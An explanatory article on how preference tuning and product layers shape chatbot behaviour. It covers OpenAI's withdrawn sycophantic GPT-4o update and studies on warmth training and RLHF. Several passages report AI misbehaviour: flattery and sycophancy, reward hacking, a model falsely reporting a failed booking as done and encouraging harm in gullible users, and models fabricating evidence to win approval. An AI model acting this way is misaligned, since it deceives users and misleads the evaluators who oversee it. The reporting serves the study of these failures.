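# Consumer preference tuning and the gap between what AI models can do and what their products show

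## How a chat product differs from the model behind it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Most people use one only through a chat product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The model is one of several components in the product. The company that runs the product chooses which model each user gets and writes instructions that the user does not see. It also trains or adjusts the model so that people rate its answers more highly, which is called preference tuning.

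These choices affect how capable, wordy and cautious the model seems, which makes it harder to tell what AI can currently do. Developers and most testers reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send it requests. The public uses the chat interface, meaning the website or app. Scores from one may not hold in the other. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put identical questions to both and found that API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average.

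### How training shapes the answers

Companies make a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict an enormous body of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge and skill but is a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from.

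Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model to imitate a broad set of good answers. For ChatGPT, these come from humans or existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes answers to a prompt, a reward signal scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Some reward signals are mechanical, such as whether code passes its tests, while others track people's reactions. OpenAI combines several, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight it gives to each shapes the finished model.

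No company can pay people to score every answer in a long training run. The usual way round this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their picks. The reward model gives each answer a single number. To connect those numbers with the raters' choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

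P(rater picks A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, then uses its scores as a reward signal for the chat model. The developer usually also adds a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version, because training too hard against an imperfect reward model produces answers that score well for bad reasons.

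The reward model learns whatever predicts the raters' choices, and nothing in the formula refers to truth. Suppose raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The formula then gives the longer answer a bonus of about 0.4 points, and reinforcement learning will push the chat model towards longer answers. The same arithmetic applies to a confident tone and to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. But this training also makes the base model's knowledge easy to access, so one has to measure its net effect on capability, which may well differ from one skill to another.

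### From message to answer

A tenant might ask a chat app whether the landlord may keep the deposit. Wang and colleagues divide the path of such a request into nine layers, and outsiders cannot see or control several of them.

The tenant's account tier helps determine which model answers, though people on every tier would say they had asked ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page current in early December 2026, people on the Free and Go plans get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model of its family. Pressing "Think" gives them more reasoning from Luna but does not switch them to a stronger model. Plus subscribers can choose GPT-6 Sol, and the more expensive plans add GPT-6 Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. Even on the $200 plan, ChatGPT switches automatically to GPT-5.6 at a medium thinking level when a subscriber uses up the week's allowance of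 GPT-6 Pro.

Software called a router may then select which model handles a request, or how much reasoning the request receives. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a test that sent individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model; the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the statement. ChatGPT at that time also passed harder questions to a reasoning model. OpenAI has since told Plus and Pro subscribers that Instant, the fast setting, does not switch to a higher setting for complex requests, even if the user types "think harder", although ChatGPT can still switch models for safety. Most company and university workspaces have also lost the automatic switch to a higher setting, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. In most Claude apps, Anthropic sends questions that trip the cybersecurity safeguards of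 Claude Fable 5.2 down to the older Opus 4.8, and those that trip its biology safeguards down to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* adds that API customers must configure this fallback themselves.

Before the tenant's question, the provider inserts a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually does not see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation, and updates to it do not apply to the API. The text of 1 September 2026, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), calls for "focused, brief, and concise" replies and for a high-level summary unless the user asks for depth. On legal questions, it calls for facts rather than confident recommendations, with a note that Claude is not a lawyer. The tenant will therefore probably get a shorter and more hedged reply than a developer who sends the same model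 the question without a system prompt. Many tenants would not consider that reply worse, though a grader who marks for completeness would.

The published prompt is only part of what the model receives. Anthropic publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the others. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt does not mention, and the reply listed further blocks of instructions for memory, search and files. A model's description of its own context is weak evidence, but this one fits what Anthropic acknowledges.

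Memory adds more text to the model's input. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 memory was on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off for Team and Enterprise. An earlier chat may therefore supply the tenant's city or the terms of the lease, whereas an API call includes no history unless the developer sends it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same prompt got different answers in API calls without history than in real users' sessions.

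The whole bundle now reaches the model's weights. Outsiders cannot verify which weights these are, because providers do not generally reveal the exact checkpoint, or saved version, behind a chat answer. Wang and colleagues could only match each product to the closest API model in the documentation. Products with different names can also share a model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

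Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The Claude app has five levels for its newer models, from low to max, and marks one as the default for each model, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. Published scores tend to come from the top of that range. Anthropic reports Fable 5.2 at its highest available effort unless it notes otherwise, and the model's 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, comes from the "extra high" level. Someone who never changes the app's default may be using less effort. The API has its own defaults. Anthropic set the default for Opus 4.7 at "high", with two levels above that, so an API score at default settings isn't necessarily the model's best either.

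A chat app can also search the web without being asked, while an API request normally uses no tools unless the developer turns them on. For the deposit question, the current local law may be more useful than anything the model learned in training. Wang and colleagues turned tools off in ChatGPT and Claude and instructed Gemini not to search, so their 3.4 points exclude anything search would have added.

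Finally, the product checks the model's output. OpenAI runs real-time checks around GPT-5.6 and may refuse some higher-risk biology and cybersecurity requests. It acknowledges that these safeguards occasionally catch legitimate requests. The tenant's question should pass, but a nurse's question about a toxin might not.

### Latent and deployed capability

With so many layers in between, "what the model can do" needs two definitions. Latent capability is the best performance a model can give on a task when someone sets it up and prompts it well, within a stated budget. The means of getting there are known as elicitation: prompting, tools, settings and further training. Many testers also build a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act in steps. If S(m, e) is the score of model m under elicitation method e, then for a budget B of money, computing or staff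 time

L = the maximum of S(m, e) over all methods e that cost no more than B

Deployed capability, D, is the score people get from the product as the company ships it, with its default settings. The gap is L − D.

Nobody can try every method, so any measured value of L is a lower bound. L also rises with the budget, so a figure for L means little unless the budget is reported with it. L is also specific to a model. The free version of ChatGPT may have a small gap when measured against Luna but will probably have a large one when measured against Astra. People arguing about AI progress often switch between these two comparisons without saying so.

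The table gives an invented example, a test of 100 problems on which a company's strongest model is the point of comparison.

| Set-up (all scores invented) | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest model before preference tuning, best method within budget | 84 | |
| Same method, after preference tuning has changed the weights | 80 | 4 |
| Same method, on the smaller model that the free plan serves | 70 | 10 |
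| Smaller model in the app at default settings, testers' wording | 58 | 12 |
| Same app, questions as ordinary users write them | 51 | 7 |

Here L is 84 and D is 51, and the 33-point gap has four sources. Tuning changed the weights. The company served a different, smaller model. The settings around the weights differed from the testers' best ones. Users also asked differently from testers, because they often leave out facts or stop after one reply, while a benchmark question is complete. The number of points each source accounts for depends on the order of the steps, because the effects interact. For instance, a small model may lose more points from low effort than a large one, so a tester who lowered the effort first would get different numbers in the middle rows but the same total.

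Fable and Mythos are an example of the same weights with different settings around them. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on. The gap is tiny, but it would probably be wider on tasks that the safeguards target.

For the same model and questions, D cannot exceed L if the budget covers the product's own set-up, because that set-up is then one of the methods compared. But D can easily exceed a plain API score, which comes from a single request without tools. In the invented example, the smaller model might get 52 through a plain API call and 58 in the app, because the app searches the web. Testers can also switch off thinking for Claude Haiku 5.5 on the API at high effort and below. The app has no such switch, so an API test with thinking off could understate what app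 users get.

A model's score can fall even when it still has the ability being tested. To check, a tester first tries other prompts, more effort and tools with the weights fixed, then perhaps a little further training. If the score recovers, the model had the ability but the product did not show it by default. If nothing within the budget restores the score, the ability is lost for practical purposes, although a later tester with a better method may still recover it. In the table, the 4-point drop from tuning counts as a lost ability because the best available method failed to reverse it. Anyone who can change the default settings can recover the 12 points lost to them.

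A Claude user who wants more than a summary can get it by asking, but a free ChatGPT user cannot select GPT-6 Sol. A biologist whose legitimate questions trigger Fable's safeguards has to apply to Anthropic's verification programme to have them adjusted.

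## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the use of user ratings in training

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Test users had liked the update, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and late on Sunday they changed the system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday 28 April they began moving everyone back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

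Fortune reported that the model enthusiastically encouraged a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". Another user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". That example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

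### How ratings entered the reward

ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback of this kind. In a longer post-mortem on 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs data to its existing ones. The update also included changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

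An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks ChatGPT to check a business plan that contains a serious arithmetical error. A correct, blunt answer points out the error and scores 1.0 on the primary signal but only 0.3 on user ratings. An agreeable answer calls the plan sound, which is wrong, and scores 0.4 and 0.8. If w is the weight on ratings, each answer's total reward is

R = (1 − w) × primary score + w × rating score

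This comes to 1 − 0.7w for the correct answer and 0.4 + 0.4w for the wrong one. The two are equal when w = 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55.

| Weight on ratings (invented) | Correct, blunt answer | Wrong, agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

When w is above 0.55, training makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one, even though the right one still scores higher on the primary signal. The threshold also depends on that signal. If another part of the update made the signal worse at detecting the error, so that the wrong answer scored 0.7 on it instead of 0.4, the threshold would drop to about 0.38. A developer who had safely set w at 0.45 would then be rewarding the wrong answer, although neither change looked dangerous alone.

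The example leaves out a third answer that points out the error kindly. If this answer scores 1.0 and 0.8, it beats both others at any weight between 0 and 1. So training on ratings need not make a model less accurate when tact is enough to please the user. Accuracy and ratings conflict when people dislike the truth however the model puts it.

OpenAI published no weights, so outsiders cannot tell how large a part the thumbs data played. It is also unclear how new the practice was. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs data this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years, but OpenAI had written a few days earlier that it already used such signals to teach its models. OpenAI had used other preference data to train GPT-4o even earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted in *As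 Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The report says that ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on data distilled from their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", and some warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. The new element in April was probably the use of thumbs data as a separate reward, in a model that OpenAI had already tuned heavily to please users.

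Meta researchers did publish the weights they gave each training goal in a similar experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They used the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot, and trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chat model, keeping the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and on safety at 0.3 and changing only the weight on hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

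| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart when they end a pleasant chat, and the most heavily tuned model began saying goodbye for no reason. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not want. Apart from this, the main change was a more cheerful tone, and answers did not get longer. Because the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, the experiment isolates the effect of user ratings far better than OpenAI's update does. The helpfulness figures come from a reward model trained on expert raters' preferences, so they do not measure how many mathematics problems each version could solve. The weights also cannot be compared directly with w in the invented example,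 because Meta used a separate set of prompts for each reward.

The hearts were also an unrepresentative sample of what people use a chatbot for. Only about 0.1% of answers received one, and Han and colleagues found them concentrated in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who gets working code from a chatbot probably runs it without rating the answer. OpenAI has not disclosed whether thumbs ratings in ChatGPT have a similar bias. If they do, a reward built on them mostly reflects the conversations in which people most want approval.

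### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI tested the update offline, using fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Staff also tried the model by hand and ran safety tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one of these, later known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back every day.

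OpenAI judges its A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. It had just trained the model on the thumbs ratings. A model trained to win users' approval will do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good. The A/B result therefore confirmed that the training had worked as designed, but it could not have shown that the design was a mistake. Meta's data show how closely popularity can be predicted without checking accuracy. Across ten earlier models, the average score from a reward model that predicts heart reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users later gave. Han and colleagues recommend using this score to decide on releases only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because alone it mainly captures positive tone.

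OpenAI had other checks, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, discouraged it. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm done by malicious users, a category that does not include bad advice given to well-meaning users.

OpenAI said that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a more definite warning. By their account, the Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had the correct diagnosis before launch. Either way,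 the company relied on the quantitative results and later called that the wrong decision. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged around the launch that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery.

It is less clear why a version that did so well in the A/B test drew such complaints. The most vocal users may not have been typical, and OpenAI has released no ratings from the days of the full rollout. Users may also have tired of the flattery, giving a compliment a thumbs-up the first time but finding it irritating by the twentieth. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

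### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launch and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it would let volunteers try some updates early, in an "alpha" phase, and explain known limitations when announcing even small updates.

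OpenAI later introduced tests for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, describes a sycophancy score that the company used as a reward signal in training, so that the model lost reward for flattery. On a fixed set of messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The live figures are better evidence, because a model trained against a sycophancy score ought to do well on a similar offline test. Both comparisons use the GPT-4o version then in service, not the one OpenAI had withdrawn.

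OpenAI also did some testing on smaller updates. After complaints that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. A user copied the announcement into *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. For an October 2025 update meant to help ChatGPT recognise distress, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and created new evaluation sets.

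OpenAI's record of communicating model changes is mixed. In August 2024, it said in its *Model Release Notes* that users tended to prefer a new GPT-4o update, but that it could not specify how the answers differed. In June 2025, it listed known limitations for an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode. The same month, it withdrew an update to the smaller o4-mini model in under a week, after automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. Between January and May 2026, it published five notes about the style of its fast Instant models. These are more specific than the 2024 note, mentioning, for instance, fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe", but none lists a known limitation. The *Model Release Notes*, which run to August 2026, also do not mention an alpha phase for a personality change.

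It is hard to check whether bad behaviour now blocks launches, because companies seldom announce the launches they block. Commercial pressure did not ease. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2, according to the Journal report that Low reposted, though it does not connect their request with sycophancy.

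OpenAI also kept user ratings in its training. It told the Journal that it had adjusted the process to keep these signals from becoming too powerful. But in a memo that December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. One person who had worked on GPT-4o recalled that training on such signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily users.

If ratings stay in the reward, a lot depends on how good the new sycophancy tests are. Five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had given a reason for doubt in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, a ticket-booking tool failed and the users could not see the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through, because reporting the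 error earned it a thumbs-down. In another, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and encouraged the behaviour in them, while giving everyone else sound advice.

These models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before the training. An average over typical conversations, like OpenAI's live figures, could also hide serious harm to a few people. The experiment used artificial users, and the researchers deliberately wrote signs of gullibility into some of the user profiles. It therefore shows that such targeting can happen, but not how often it happens in real products.

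### Whether the model lost any skill

OpenAI reported no loss of skill in mathematics or coding. It said its offline tests, which covered both, "generally looked good", and its release note of 25 April claimed better problem-solving in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. But the company gave no scores. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that the update was available only in ChatGPT, not through the API. Outside testers had only a few days to examine the update and had to type their tests into the app, so they could have missed a small loss.

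Evidence from GPT-4o's earlier development suggests that training on user signals neither raised nor lowered its measured skill much. People who worked on the model told the Journal that prerelease versions trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected when the public voted between anonymous answers.

After the update, people who asked about a plan, a manuscript or a belief they were attached to got less honest advice than before, so deployed capability fell for those tasks. Latent capability is harder to judge. By OpenAI's account, the new system prompt relieved much of the problem on Sunday night without a change to the weights, so the model could evidently still give more balanced answers under different instructions. How much of its former behaviour returned is unknown. OpenAI published no measurements,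 and in the GPT-5 system card it described system prompts as having a more limited effect than further training.

ChatGPT was still sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and Altman had complained that the "last couple of" updates, including GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back no further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that it did not want to lose. ChatGPT's default model was therefore both more sycophantic and better at technical work than it had been earlier in the year, and a user who judged its intelligence by its manner could have concluded that it was getting worse. Because OpenAI had changed skill and personality in the same updates, it is impossible to tell from this history whether one came at the expense of the other. Later experiments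 found that training models specifically for warmth made them less accurate.

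## Experiments that train models to be warmer or better liked

Tuning a model to please people might damage its abilities or only change how it answers. Researchers can distinguish these effects by changing one aspect of a model's training and giving the original and altered versions the same questions.

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for any ability a model loses through tuning. When tuning with human feedback was new, many critics took the opposite view, that the method was "just style transfer". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) records that view and argues that it held the field back. In the experiments so far, tuning has mostly left models' knowledge in place, but it has made them more confident than their accuracy justifies and more likely to give in when a user disagrees.

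### Training five models to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to be warmer. The models, which their developers had already tuned for chat, were two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral Small, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The training data came from 1,617 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and shared publicly. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies in these conversations to sound warmer. Its instructions, which appear in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, while keeping every fact unchanged and adding little length.

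The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train each model to imitate the rewritten replies. Training ran for ten passes through the data, but they tested the version saved after the second pass because the warmth of the answers levelled off from there. The training used no raters or reward signals, so the experiment tests only the effect of a warm style, not preference tuning as a whole.

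Both versions of each model then answered questions from four sets in free text. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. The third set has 125 prompts that test whether the model will endorse disinformation. MedQA has medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as if a user were asking about a brother or a daughter. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human grades.

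The warm models made more mistakes on every test. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.4 points after Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for differences between models and tests. That is a large change, since the original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives an example on its project page for the study, a popular myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one called coughing "an interesting response".

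The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, which probably describes the worst combinations of model and question, since the average is lower. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate", which is a different measure. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 50%, for example, is 30 percentage points, but it makes the model 37.5% less accurate.

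The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 points to 11.9. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. In another version, the user stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', or 12.1 points higher if the message was also emotional. Testing only plain questions would therefore underestimate the problem for the people most likely to want a warm chatbot.

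### Whether warmth or retraining did the damage

Any retraining can disturb a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points above those of the originals to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than those of the warm models. The warm and cold versions of the open models were trained with identical settings, but GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for the cold version because training was otherwise unstable, so that comparison is less exact. Length did not explain the result either. Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points.

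Training a model to be cold also changes its style, however, and directness may itself protect accuracy. If so, comparing warm models with cold ones makes warmth look worse than it is. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) used a more neutral control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They drew 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and used them to train two versions of three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. One version learned from the original ChatGPT replies and the other from warm rewrites. The table averages the changes over the three models.

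| Test | After training on original replies | After training on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −13.3 points | −8.0 points |
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on ordinary replies did about as much harm as training on warm ones, and more in mathematics. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the harm to a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

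The two studies overlap less than they seem to. Ibrahim and colleagues did not make a cold version of their smallest model, while Shi and colleagues ran their control only on small models, which tend to lose skills more easily in retraining. Shi and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many conversations, and their versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple choice, which gives a model little chance to soften a correction. The original replies may also have been poor training material, since they came from a version of ChatGPT older than the models being trained. For small models, an unknown share of the loss attributed to warmth probably comes from retraining itself. The evidence that warmth causes the loss is stronger for the larger models, but nobody has yet run a neutral control on them with free-text answers.

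A second experiment by Shi and colleagues does suggest that warmth has an effect. They assembled 4,803 examples that matched the tasks in the tests, and GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set was warm throughout, while the other suited its tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. With well-matched data, even the uniformly warm training lowered the Llama model's mathematics score by only 1 point and did not lower its scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA.

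The exception was MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives without pressure. Uniform warmth lowered the three models' honesty scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the tone was suited to the task, the changes were −8, +20 and −6 points. MASK had only 125 questions, so each figure is noisy, but all three models were more honest with the varied tone than with uniform warmth. According to the paper's abstract, warmth is not the root cause of the losses, but that claim fits the factual recall results better than the MASK results.

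### Whether the knowledge is still there

Warmth training does not seem to have erased knowledge in most of the models, since that should also have lowered their scores on broad tests of ability. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Standard tests would therefore have shown no problem with most of these models.

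Prompting gives more direct evidence, because a system prompt does not change a model's weights. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of the original models the warmth instructions as a system prompt. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after training, but the losses reached 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama when users stated a false belief. Shi and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-4o mini, and its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. The model scored highest on TriviaQA with different instructions, to be warm on emotional matters and direct on facts. In these cases the whole loss was in deployed capability, and better instructions could undo it.

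A prompt for tone can raise a model's accuracy in one subject and lower it in another, so testing only one subject can be misleading. The warm prompt raised the small Llama's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, probably because its detailed instructions led the model to reason more carefully. The same prompt halved the model's medical reasoning score, from 43.4% to 21.7%.

The best-known comparison of a model before and after the full tuning process is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before tuning and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pre-training. The result makes it unlikely that tuning removed much of GPT-4's knowledge, but it is weak evidence about conversation, where a model has to write its own answer and may have to contradict someone.

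The larger warm models, too, most likely kept their knowledge but used it less reliably. A tester could check this by asking them the same medical questions with an instruction to put accuracy first.

### When people approve wrong answers

Preference tuning can also mislead the people who judge a model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback on two tasks. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests.

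The researchers trained the reading model, a small Llama 2, against two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares two anonymous answers, and the other on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of story. For programming, the researchers rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated the brief checks that evaluators tend to make.

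| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements on the task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that compares the two changes, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. The tuned reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The tuned programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that often passed every test the students thought of. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, so laziness does not explain their mistakes.

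These figures became a standard illustration of the dangers of training on approval, but the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens (word pieces). In about 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story. A model in that position can only learn to sound right, because it lacks the facts and would get no reward for using them.

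Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original set-up had produced no gain. When they cut the stories short again, Llama 3.1 learned little but did not get worse.

The replication covered one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The cuts were less severe in programming, where they affected about a third of the problems. The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because human raters often have to work without the full facts. That is true of many people who rate chatbot answers, but the original paper did not mention the cuts.

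The false-approval rates still measure how often hurried people accepted these models' wrong answers, but they are weak evidence about what ordinary preference tuning does. The same kind of training made the model more accurate when the reward model could see the story. The critics accept that training on approval can reward deception. Carroll had already worked on the experiment in which a model learned to tell simulated users that a failed ticket booking had gone through. The critics argue that this risk is better established for training on ordinary users' reactions than for training on paid raters' judgements.

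### Confidence before and after tuning

People decide whether to trust an answer partly by how sure it sounds. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it rates 80% likely to be correct are right 80% of the time. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence.

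Researchers often summarise this as the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − confidence|)

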